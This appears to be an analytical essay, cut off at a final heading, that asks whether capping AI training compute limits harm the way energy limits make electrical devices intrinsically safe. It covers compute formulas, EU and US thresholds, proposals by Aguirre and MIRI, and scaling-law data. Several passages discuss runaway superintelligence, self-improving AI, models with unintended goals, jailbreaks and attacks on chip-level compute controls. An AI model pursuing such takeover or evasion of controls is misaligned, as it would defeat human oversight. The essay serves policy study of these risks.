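# Why training compute limits what an AI model can do but not the harm of a single output

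## Training compute, legal thresholds and energy limits

Engineers make some electrical devices safe by capping the energy in them. The computation used to train an AI model can also be measured, and several governments already use the amount to decide which AI developers must follow special rules. Whether capping that computation could make a model safe in the same way depends on what each number measures and how closely it tracks harm.

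### Counting computation

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. A program runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

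The unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into producing a model's weights. Inference-time compute is the number of FLOP that the finished model uses to produce its outputs. (A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name.)

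For most language models a short formula gives the training compute closely enough:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run, counting repeats. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, explains the six on its methods page, *Estimation*. To process one token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or 2N for the "forward pass". Training also needs a "backward pass", which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The total is 6N per token. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network on any given token, N should count only the active parameters.

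For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. One of Epoch AI's worked examples assumes that the V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, runs at 30% of that peak during training. At that rate, training the model would take about 11 million chip-days, or about three years on 10,000 chips.

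Running the model takes far less compute per token than training it, because it requires only the forward pass, which uses 2N, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and the model would have to write about 45 billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did.

Developers often don't disclose N and D, so outsiders have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they may be, from a factor of 3 in either direction for the best grade to a factor of about 31 for the worst. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 gets the worst grade because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

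### What the law does with the number

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also place a model in that class by decision, whatever its training compute, and must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

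When a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (which includes attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider may argue in the notification that the model is not among the most capable, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several other parts of it, but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

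A legal threshold needs a rule about what compute to count, and 6ND is only a starting point. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act tell providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the provider does not publish. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing and failed experiments does not count. If the new model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model (distillation), the compute that went into the parent does not count either. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% in the estimate.

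Three American states set the threshold ten times higher. Laws passed by California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026 all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Developers of such models must publish reports about them and report serious safety incidents, and may not retaliate against staff who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, chiefly to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits of these larger developers. Only a handful of models were above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

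The example model's training compute, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 3.6 times the European threshold and 36% of the American one. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations as a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois. An error of 30% in the compute figure would not change either result. An outsider's estimate could be off by a factor of 3 either way, giving a range from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, so even an estimate with Epoch AI's best grade could not rule out that the model was over the American threshold. With the same number of parameters, the model would cross that threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens.

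Each of these thresholds is an amount of compute above which a developer takes on certain duties. A developer who fulfills those duties may train a model with 10^27 FLOP or more. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but no specific amount of compute triggers such an order. A compute cap, by contrast, is an amount that a developer may not exceed. Whether a cap could work as an energy limit does is a separate question from how well the existing thresholds identify risky models.

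### Energy as the cause of injury

The case for energy limits begins with the psychologist James Gibson, who argued in 1961 that physical injury always results from a transfer of energy. William Haddon, a physician who later led the US road safety agency, used this idea to develop a method of preventing injuries. *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* (Haddon, 1973) contains the best-known version of that method.

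In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker summarise the theory that damage occurs when energy reaches the body in quantities, or at rates, that the body cannot withstand. The energy may be kinetic, thermal, chemical or electrical, or it may be ionizing radiation. Falls, burns and electric shocks all involve a transfer of energy to the body, much as different infections all involve an agent passing to a host. Because the rate matters as well as the amount, a seat belt can reduce injury without reducing the kinetic energy of a crash, by spreading the transfer over a longer time and a larger part of the body.

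Haddon's first strategy is "preventing the marshalling of the energy in the first place". Runyan and Baker illustrate it with products that manufacturers could choose not to make, such as all-terrain vehicles and certain handguns. Most of the other nine strategies interrupt the transfer of energy. Most of the ten change the surroundings rather than relying on people's knowledge or good habits, which is why Runyan and Baker expect those strategies to succeed more often.

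The first strategy works because energy is conserved, so a device cannot deliver more energy than it holds or receives. If that amount is less than the minimum that could injure a person, the device cannot injure anyone by releasing it, however it does so.

However, a small release of energy can set off a large one. A cubic metre of methane at room conditions gives off about 33 million joules when it burns, and the spark that lights it can carry less than a thousandth of a joule. A limit on the device's energy is still useful, but for a different reason, because the gas needs a minimum energy to ignite and experimenters can measure it.

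### Intrinsic safety

Instruments in mines, refineries and chemical plants often have to work in air that may contain flammable gas. They can be put in a housing strong enough to contain an explosion, or they can be made intrinsically safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive atmospheres, Part 11* (2008), which reproduces the 2006 edition of the international standard IEC 60079-11, defines intrinsic safety as a type of protection that keeps the electrical energy in the apparatus and its exposed wiring below the level at which a spark or a hot surface could ignite the gas.

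That level depends on the gas. The National Bureau of Standards' *Is Hydrogen Safe?* (1976) gives the minimum ignition energy in air as 0.29 millijoules (thousandths of a joule) for methane and 0.02 for hydrogen. The OECD's *Hydrogen safety aspects* gives the same figure for hydrogen, at a concentration of about 23%; much leaner or richer mixtures need more energy. A static spark from a person's body can carry 10 millijoules, which is 34 times the minimum for methane and 500 times the minimum for hydrogen.

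A designer keeps a circuit below such levels by limiting both the energy that flows into it and the energy it can store. To limit the flow, designers often install a safety barrier on the line that feeds the instrument, outside the dangerous area. A resistor in the barrier limits the current. Zener diodes, which begin to conduct when the voltage passes a set value, divert any excess to earth, and a fuse protects the diodes. Stored energy needs a separate limit because a capacitor can discharge all of it in one spark. A capacitor's energy is ½CV², where C here stands for capacitance and V for voltage. A one-microfarad capacitor at 24 volts holds 0.29 millijoules, right at the methane minimum and some fourteen times the minimum for hydrogen. Designers supplement this calculation with the standard, which gives the permitted capacitance for each voltage and group of gases and describes an apparatus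 for testing circuits with real sparks.

At the strictest level of protection, "ia", the circuit must be unable to ignite the gas in normal operation, with any one fault, and with any two faults together. The assessor chooses the most harmful faults. Level "ib" allows for one fault and level "ic" for none. A cable that breaks, shorts or touches earth does not count toward the two faults, because the standard treats that as part of normal operation. If a part does not meet the standard's construction rules, the assessor assumes that it fails in the most harmful way and does not count that failure either. The circuit must also pass with a safety factor of 1.5 in normal operation and with one fault. With two faults the factor drops to 1.0, which leaves no extra margin. American mine regulators have used a similar test for methane, which the Bureau of Mines describes as a factor of 1.5 on energy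 plus two worst-case faults.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about how parts can fail. The standard classes certain parts as "infallible", including current-limiting resistors and transformers of approved construction. The assessor may assume that these parts will not fail in specified ways because such failures are so unlikely. If one of these resistors did short-circuit, the circuit could exceed its energy limit.

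The ignition energy is also less exact than it looks in a table. Bane and Shepherd (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of Electrostatic Spark Ignition*, fired sparks of different energies into mixtures of hydrogen, oxygen and argon and found that the probability of ignition rises with energy, with no single threshold. The probability reached one half at 0.143 millijoules with 7% hydrogen and at 0.952 millijoules with 5%. It also depended on the length of the spark. They could not attach a probability to the classic published minimums because the early experimenters did not record enough about their tests. An intrinsically safe circuit therefore makes ignition very improbable, and the safety factor has to cover a margin that is not known exactly.

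Engineers accept these conditions because an energy limit also protects against faults they didn't foresee. Most safety work requires a list of the things that can go wrong, and the list is never complete. With an energy limit, the designer doesn't need to predict whether a rat will gnaw the cable, water will get into a connector or a technician will cross two wires. Any of these faults can release only the energy in the circuit, which is too little to ignite the gas as long as the parts that enforce the limit hold. Proposals for a hard cap on training compute are meant to give regulators the same kind of limit for AI, a single number that they can check in advance and that holds whatever goes wrong later.

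## The argument that a compute cap works like an energy limit

The argument has three steps, and the last follows from the other two:

1. Training compute limits a model's capability, meaning how well it performs tasks.
2. A model's capability limits the harm it can do.
3. So a cap on training compute limits the harm, whatever goes wrong.

Let C be training compute, K capability and H harm. The argument assumes that K is at most f(C) and H is at most g(K), where f and g are increasing functions. If the law caps C at C*, then H is at most g(f(C*)). This conclusion follows from the premises, but they require f(C) and g(K) to be strict upper limits. If capable models merely tend to do more harm than weak ones, a weak model can still do great harm in an exceptional case, and safety engineering is largely about exceptional cases. The cap also has to be low enough that society could bear a loss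 of g(f(C*)).

"What training compute limits: how much a model can learn" examines the link from compute to capability, and the sections on algorithmic efficiency and inference-time compute examine how much that link weakens over time. "What determines the harm of a single output" and "Whether severe harm requires a capable model" examine the link from capability to harm.

The argument is appealing because a compute cap is supposed to limit harm whatever goes wrong. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who build very reliable devices know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about, and that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company by itself. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual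 work.) A commenter replies that engineers could still limit the physical resources such an AI needs, such as compute or electricity, or build a switch that cuts power to its data center, without predicting what it will do.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning to argue against relying on tests of finished models. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from a long record of known failures. Advanced AI has no such record, and tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers somebody thought to test for. A limit on compute doesn't require a list of dangers and takes effect before the model exists. However, the paper describes compute as an indirect proxy for risk, which is a weaker claim than that limiting compute puts a ceiling on harm. It would also use broad capability tests to decide when to revise the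 limit.

### The proposed caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes two hard limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The computation behind any output of a model may not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and a running AI system may not compute faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Both figures are starting points that governments could adjust. The first limit is ten times the American reporting threshold and about 28 times the training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed would reach the second limit, and they would need just under four months to perform 10^27 operations.

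Aguirre defines the computation "behind" an output using a "compute causal graph" in the essay's *Appendixes*. The graph contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its training data. If another model wrote some of that data, the graph also includes that model's training, and so on backwards. The tracing stops where a person made a significant change to the input. Computations are included when it is unclear whether they could have affected the output. The graph excludes trial models that people looked at and threw away.

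This rule is much stricter than the European one, which leaves out the compute used to train a parent model. Suppose a developer trains a small model on answers from the 400-billion-parameter model and spends 10^23 FLOP on the whole job, including generating the answers. Under the European guidelines, the small model counts as 10^23 FLOP. Aguirre would add the parent's 3.6 × 10^25, for a total of 3.61 × 10^25. His method stops developers from passing a large model's capability down to a small model that counts as using little compute.

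Training makes up almost all of the total for an ordinary answer, because writing the answer takes comparatively little compute. The 10^27 FLOP limit is therefore in practice a limit on training, and Aguirre relies on the speed limit to restrain the model once it is running.

Aguirre wants the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work and that people cannot control. He calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and grants that the caps could leave some powerful and dangerous systems legal. He thinks a cap would probably not prevent an AGI able to disrupt society unless the cap were quite low. For such systems, *Keep the Future Human* adds strict legal liability, licensing and safety standards. An earlier version of the proposal, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), also called for separate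 measures against impersonation, job losses, manipulation and AI help with weapons.

Compute can be a poor guide to risk even if it correlates fairly strongly with capability and capability correlates fairly strongly with risk, because these two correlations don't guarantee even a weak one between compute and risk. If both were 0.7, the correlation between compute and risk could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. (The range is 0.7 × 0.7 plus or minus the square root of (1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.49), or 0.49 ± 0.51.) The 0.7s are only an illustration, as nobody has measured either correlation for AI risk in general.

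The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants far lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It sets three levels:

- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.
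- No run that trains an existing model further may exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The example model used 36 times the compute that the treaty would allow. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty would limit further training mainly to stop people from improving those models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an international technical body that could update the limits and pause an approved run if it found something alarming. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips, because MIRI doesn't expect compute limits to be enough by themselves.

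Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. They see a parallel based on two premises, that more capable models take larger training runs and that more capable models are more hazardous. Bombs differ from models in that a bomb's yield is itself the energy that does the damage, about 6 × 10^14 joules at 150 kilotons.

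MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) had called for a cap two years earlier in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time magazine. He demanded an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and a ceiling on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He gave no figure for the ceiling, but wanted it to fall over the years as training became more efficient.

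These proposals are all mainly about superintelligence. Aguirre, MIRI and Yudkowsky don't go as far as claiming that a compute cap limits harm in general, as an energy limit does. That claim is still worth testing, because a regulator who adopted a cap would be tempted to treat models below it as safe.

### What makes an energy limit work

An energy limit protects people because energy has four properties. Engineers can measure it in advance, no fault in the device can create more of it, and nobody can multiply it without supplying the extra energy. The fourth property is that energy either causes the injury directly or must reach a minimum amount before the harmful event can start. Training compute shares some of these properties.

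Training compute is easy to estimate before a run begins. The developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in advance, and the formula 6ND gives the total. The MIRI treaty would require the developer to submit that estimate, along with the code and data, before starting. It would also stop developers from lowering the count by changing the number format in which the chips calculate.

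Inspectors could also check the hardware, because the treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could not practically break the main limit. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be badly wrong, as Epoch AI's grades show, but an inspector with the training code would have information that outsiders lack. Capability can't be checked in a comparable way, because there is no formula for it and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

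An energy limit holds whatever fault occurs, and this is partly true of a compute cap. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules, a thief steals the weights, or training leaves the model with a goal that its developer never intended, the fault doesn't add to the compute used in training. The model can still do only what its training, tools and computing time allow. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, by contrast, can miss kinds of requests that its designers did not foresee.

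But people can make a model more capable after training, without anything going wrong, by training it further, connecting it to other software or letting it compute for longer on each problem. It is as if the owner of an intrinsically safe instrument could fit a larger battery. A cap on the original training run does not prevent this. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training and Aguirre's speed limit are both meant to address it.

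A cap also depends on the parts that enforce it. Aguirre wants AI chips to have built-in controls that let a chip connect only to approved chips and stop it once it has used its licensed amount of computation. These controls would do the job that the "infallible" resistor does in an intrinsically safe circuit, but they would have to survive deliberate attacks, possibly by governments, rather than just wear and accidents.

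The larger difference is in what an assessor can work out from each limit. For a circuit, the assessor can introduce the two most harmful faults, calculate the largest possible spark and compare it with what would ignite the gas. No formula turns 10^24 FLOP into the most harmful thing that a model could write or do. Even below the limit, MIRI's own draft would let the technical body halt a training run that showed worrying capabilities, a power it would hardly need if the limit alone made the run safe.

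Compute fails the no-multiplication condition. Once a capacitor releases its energy in one place, it can't release that energy somewhere else, and a second capacitor needs its own charge. Training, however, produces a file that can be copied. At two bytes per weight, the file for the 400-billion-parameter model is 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about 11 minutes. Training the model took about 11 million chip-days on the older chips in Epoch AI's example, but the copy has all the capability of the original without further training.

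One reason Aguirre gives for regulating hardware instead of software is that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. That is a good reason to control chips before a model exists, but once the model exists, it can be copied and spread just as easily, which weakens the cap.

Running the copies takes compute, which limits how many can work at once but not how much they can do in total. Running a model takes a third as many operations per token as training it, so in the same time and at the same efficiency, the chips that trained the example model could write three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 45 trillion. They could then write 45 trillion more. If no single output can do more harm than h, and people obtain n outputs, the harms of the individual outputs can add up to as much as n × h. A cap on training might hold down h but doesn't limit n. Similarly,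 in nuclear arms control, the 1974 treaty capped the size of tests, and a separate treaty, START in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads.

Aguirre's speed limit does limit the number of copies of a model, though loosely. Because the causal graph is a set of computations, it includes the model's training only once, even when a million copies contribute to the same output. Each copy adds only the computation used to run it. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the example model could write 125 million tokens per second. Aguirre put the speed of human thought at around 7 tokens per second, so one system running at the limit would equal about 18 million copies thinking at human speed. A second, unconnected system would have its own allowance. Aguirre acknowledged in 2023 that many networks, each under the cap, might together amount to superhuman AI. He expected such a collection to be easier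 to manage than a single giant network if people designed it so that they could inspect how its parts worked together.

Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using the many models whose weights developers have already published. So their treaty leaves existing models in use and tries to prevent the training of more dangerous ones. If somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, they write, governments would also need to control the running of models, which would be more intrusive.

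Training compute doesn't injure people the way energy does in a fall or an electric shock. The energy used to train a model heated chips in a data center, perhaps a year before anyone read the output, and none of it reaches the person the output harms.

Intrinsic safety is the closer comparison, because it also deals with a small cause that can have a large effect. It limits the energy of a circuit's sparks, but not the size of the explosion if the gas ignites. This works only because the gas has a minimum ignition energy, which gives designers a limit to keep the circuit below. A weaker spark heats a tiny pocket of gas, which cools before the flame can spread.

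No minimum length, generation compute or training compute separates harmful messages from harmless ones. Suppose a worker at a chemical plant asks a model whether a tank is empty and opens it when the model answers "yes". If the tank is full, that single word has caused an accident. The example model needs only 8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate one token, which an H100 at full speed completes in less than a thousandth of a second, and a program with no training at all can print "yes". The size of the loss depends on what is in the tank and on whether anyone checks, so the word would be just as dangerous from a model trained with 10^20 FLOP as from one trained with 10^27.

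Some harmful messages are much harder to produce. A workable design for a new pathogen takes knowledge and skill, and for any given training method there is presumably some amount of compute below which no model could supply it. That minimum depends on the message and the reader, since a trained virologist needs less help than a beginner, whereas methane's ignition energy is the same whoever causes the spark. A regulator who set one cap for all harmful messages would have to set it below the lowest minimum, which is zero in the tank example.

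The comparison works best for the danger that concerns Aguirre and MIRI. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the link between capability and that harm holds by definition. The process Aguirre fears, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, also resembles ignition. It would start small and then sustain itself, and it plausibly cannot begin until models are good enough at AI research.

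Nobody has measured how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and chose a low limit because of it. Aguirre's limit is 1,000 times higher. Some of the difference comes from how the two proposals count compute and how much each would give up for safety, but such a wide gap also shows how little anyone knows about the danger threshold. Multiplying methane's minimum ignition energy by 1,000 would raise it from 0.29 to 290 millijoules, which is 29 times the energy of a static spark from a person's body. Experimenters measured methane's minimum by igniting small samples of gas many times, which they could do safely because the test vessel contained each explosion.

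## What training compute limits: how much a model can learn

The argument's first premise is that a model's capability K cannot exceed f(C), an increasing function of its training compute C. Researchers have measured something close to this function since about 2020, mostly by training many models of different sizes and comparing how well they predict text.

### How prediction improves with compute

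These experiments measure loss. The loss on each token in a text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token when predicting it from the text before it. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

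Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss, which shrinks as N and D grow but never reaches zero.

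Earlier work had advised developers to use a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make models larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly three. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as the older Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was over 7 points higher than Gopher's score.

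The advice held up better than the formula's original numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and found that the 2022 fit did not match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the results. The two versions are:

- 2022: L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.339 + 411/D^0.285
- 2024: L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

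The 2022 version implies that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected version gives about 20.

To see what the formula implies for compute, suppose a developer has a fixed budget C. Because C = 6ND, more parameters leave fewer tokens, D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss becomes

A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, A/N^α falls and B(6N/C)^β rises. The sum is lowest where a small change in N moves both by the same amount, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Along this best split, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these back makes both parts of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate:

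L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly a third of the reducible loss. With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.155, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70, a 30% reduction. The corrected exponents give 0.178, a 34% reduction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports 0.16 using a neural network fitted in place of the formula, which would mean a 31% reduction.

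The corrected fit gives these values for the best split:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| 10^27 | 0.042 | 1.859 |

The top row shows MIRI's proposed limit on training, and the bottom row shows Aguirre's. A thousand times more compute lowers the total loss by only 5%, but it lowers the reducible loss, the part that training can remove, by 71%. The 400-billion-parameter example model has a reducible loss of 0.076, about 1% above the lowest its budget allows.

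These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, since the example model has 25 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula. The loss floor, E, is also uncertain. The correction changed it by 0.12, which is more than the entire reducible loss at 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers also disagree about the formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla fitting method as widely used, but *Skaling* (2026) presents a rival formula that fits the same training runs more closely. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling, finds that choices in training and curve fitting can lead to very different conclusions. The practical advice is more reliable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that it holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

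Developers don't always follow that advice, because a small model is cheaper to run. Many deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). These models use more compute than they needed to reach their loss, so judging them by training compute overestimates their ability.

### From prediction to capability

A lower loss means better predictions averaged over all kinds of text. Researchers can't tell from the loss whether a model can repair a program or plan an experiment, so they use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability, because models below that range all score near zero and models above it all score near 100%.

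Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − d)))

where K is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when K equals d. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can estimate all the values together, much as an examiner can compare students who sat overlapping exams. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

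They then compared capability with training compute inside families of models that share the same methods and data, and fitted a straight line:

K = m ln C + b

Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Their slopes m were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, for an average of 0.168. Multiplying by ln 10 gives the gain from ten times the compute, which is about 0.39 on average and between 0.28 and 0.46 for the individual families. The average gain is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fitting one line through all the models gives a steeper slope of 0.22, but this is probably too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

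If the average slope held up to 10^27 FLOP, a model trained at Aguirre's limit would be 1.16 units above one trained at MIRI's with the same methods and data. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The gain in capability would be large, though modest for a thousand times the compute.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Converting from the earlier scale, ten times the compute corresponds to very roughly 10 points. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 140 to 150 points raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI calculates the index using only benchmark scores, so the link between compute and capability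 is a finding rather than something built into the index.

Training compute accounts for only part of recent progress. The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, that growth would account for about half of the rise.

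A single score also hides a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its field. This is a problem for regulators because a model built only for work on viruses or software attacks could score low on a general scale.

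*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest study of the spread around the line. It compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(score/(1 − score)), by 0.79. That would raise a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, from 30% to about 49%.

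Compute explained only 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models. It explained 80 to 90% at the frontier, because compute there had grown nearly 5,000-fold and outweighed the other factors. Among smaller models, who built the model and how mattered far more. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result.

Even models from one developer differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Two such models with equal training compute could score 60% and 30%. Some of this spread must come from errors in the data, since the study relies on outside estimates of compute for the largest models, but the main pattern stayed the same without those models. The study left out reasoning models, which compute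 for longer before answering.

### How much a model can store

Any information a model can use without looking it up is stored in its weights, which cannot hold more information than they have bits. The example model has 16 bits per weight, so its limit is 800 gigabytes, and training can use only part of this space.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token from 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so every token carried exactly 11 bits. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to generalize from, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. To calculate how much each model had stored, they took the number of bits needed to encode the data without the model and subtracted the number needed with its help. As they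 enlarged the dataset, the stored amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best possible weights.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to store. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), models in earlier experiments with invented facts stored about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorize random labels. In all these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

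At 3.6 bits per parameter, the example model could hold 1.44 trillion bits, or 180 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 100 gigabytes. Both figures assume that results from models with a few million parameters also hold for one with 400 billion, which nobody has checked directly.

Either amount is far less than the training text contains. If E is right, each token carries at least 2.6 bits of information that no predictor could guess, so 15 trillion tokens carry about 4.9 terabytes of it. The model could store less than 4% of that word for word and has to rely on general patterns for the rest. Morris and colleagues found that their small models began to generalize once the dataset exceeded the models' capacity.

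Training compute affects how much a model can store only by limiting how many parameters it can have. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, the optimal model size at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 96 billion parameters, enough to store 43 gigabytes.

Harmful messages can be much smaller. "Yes" takes three bytes, and a command that deletes every file on a server can take fewer than ten. A paragraph of instructions takes perhaps 500 bytes, so 180 gigabytes would hold 360 million such paragraphs. The smallest model that Morris and colleagues measured had 80,400 parameters and stored 42 kilobytes, enough for about 85 such paragraphs. Training it took roughly 6 × 10^16 FLOP, which is about a minute on one H100 chip and one 16-millionth of MIRI's limit.

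Anyone who trains a tiny model to recite a dangerous paragraph must already have the paragraph, and could send it as a text file. The storage limit therefore has little to do with the worry that capable models might work out dangerous things nobody gave them. But even a model trained under a compute cap could be large enough to contain a harmful message.

### What kind of bound this is

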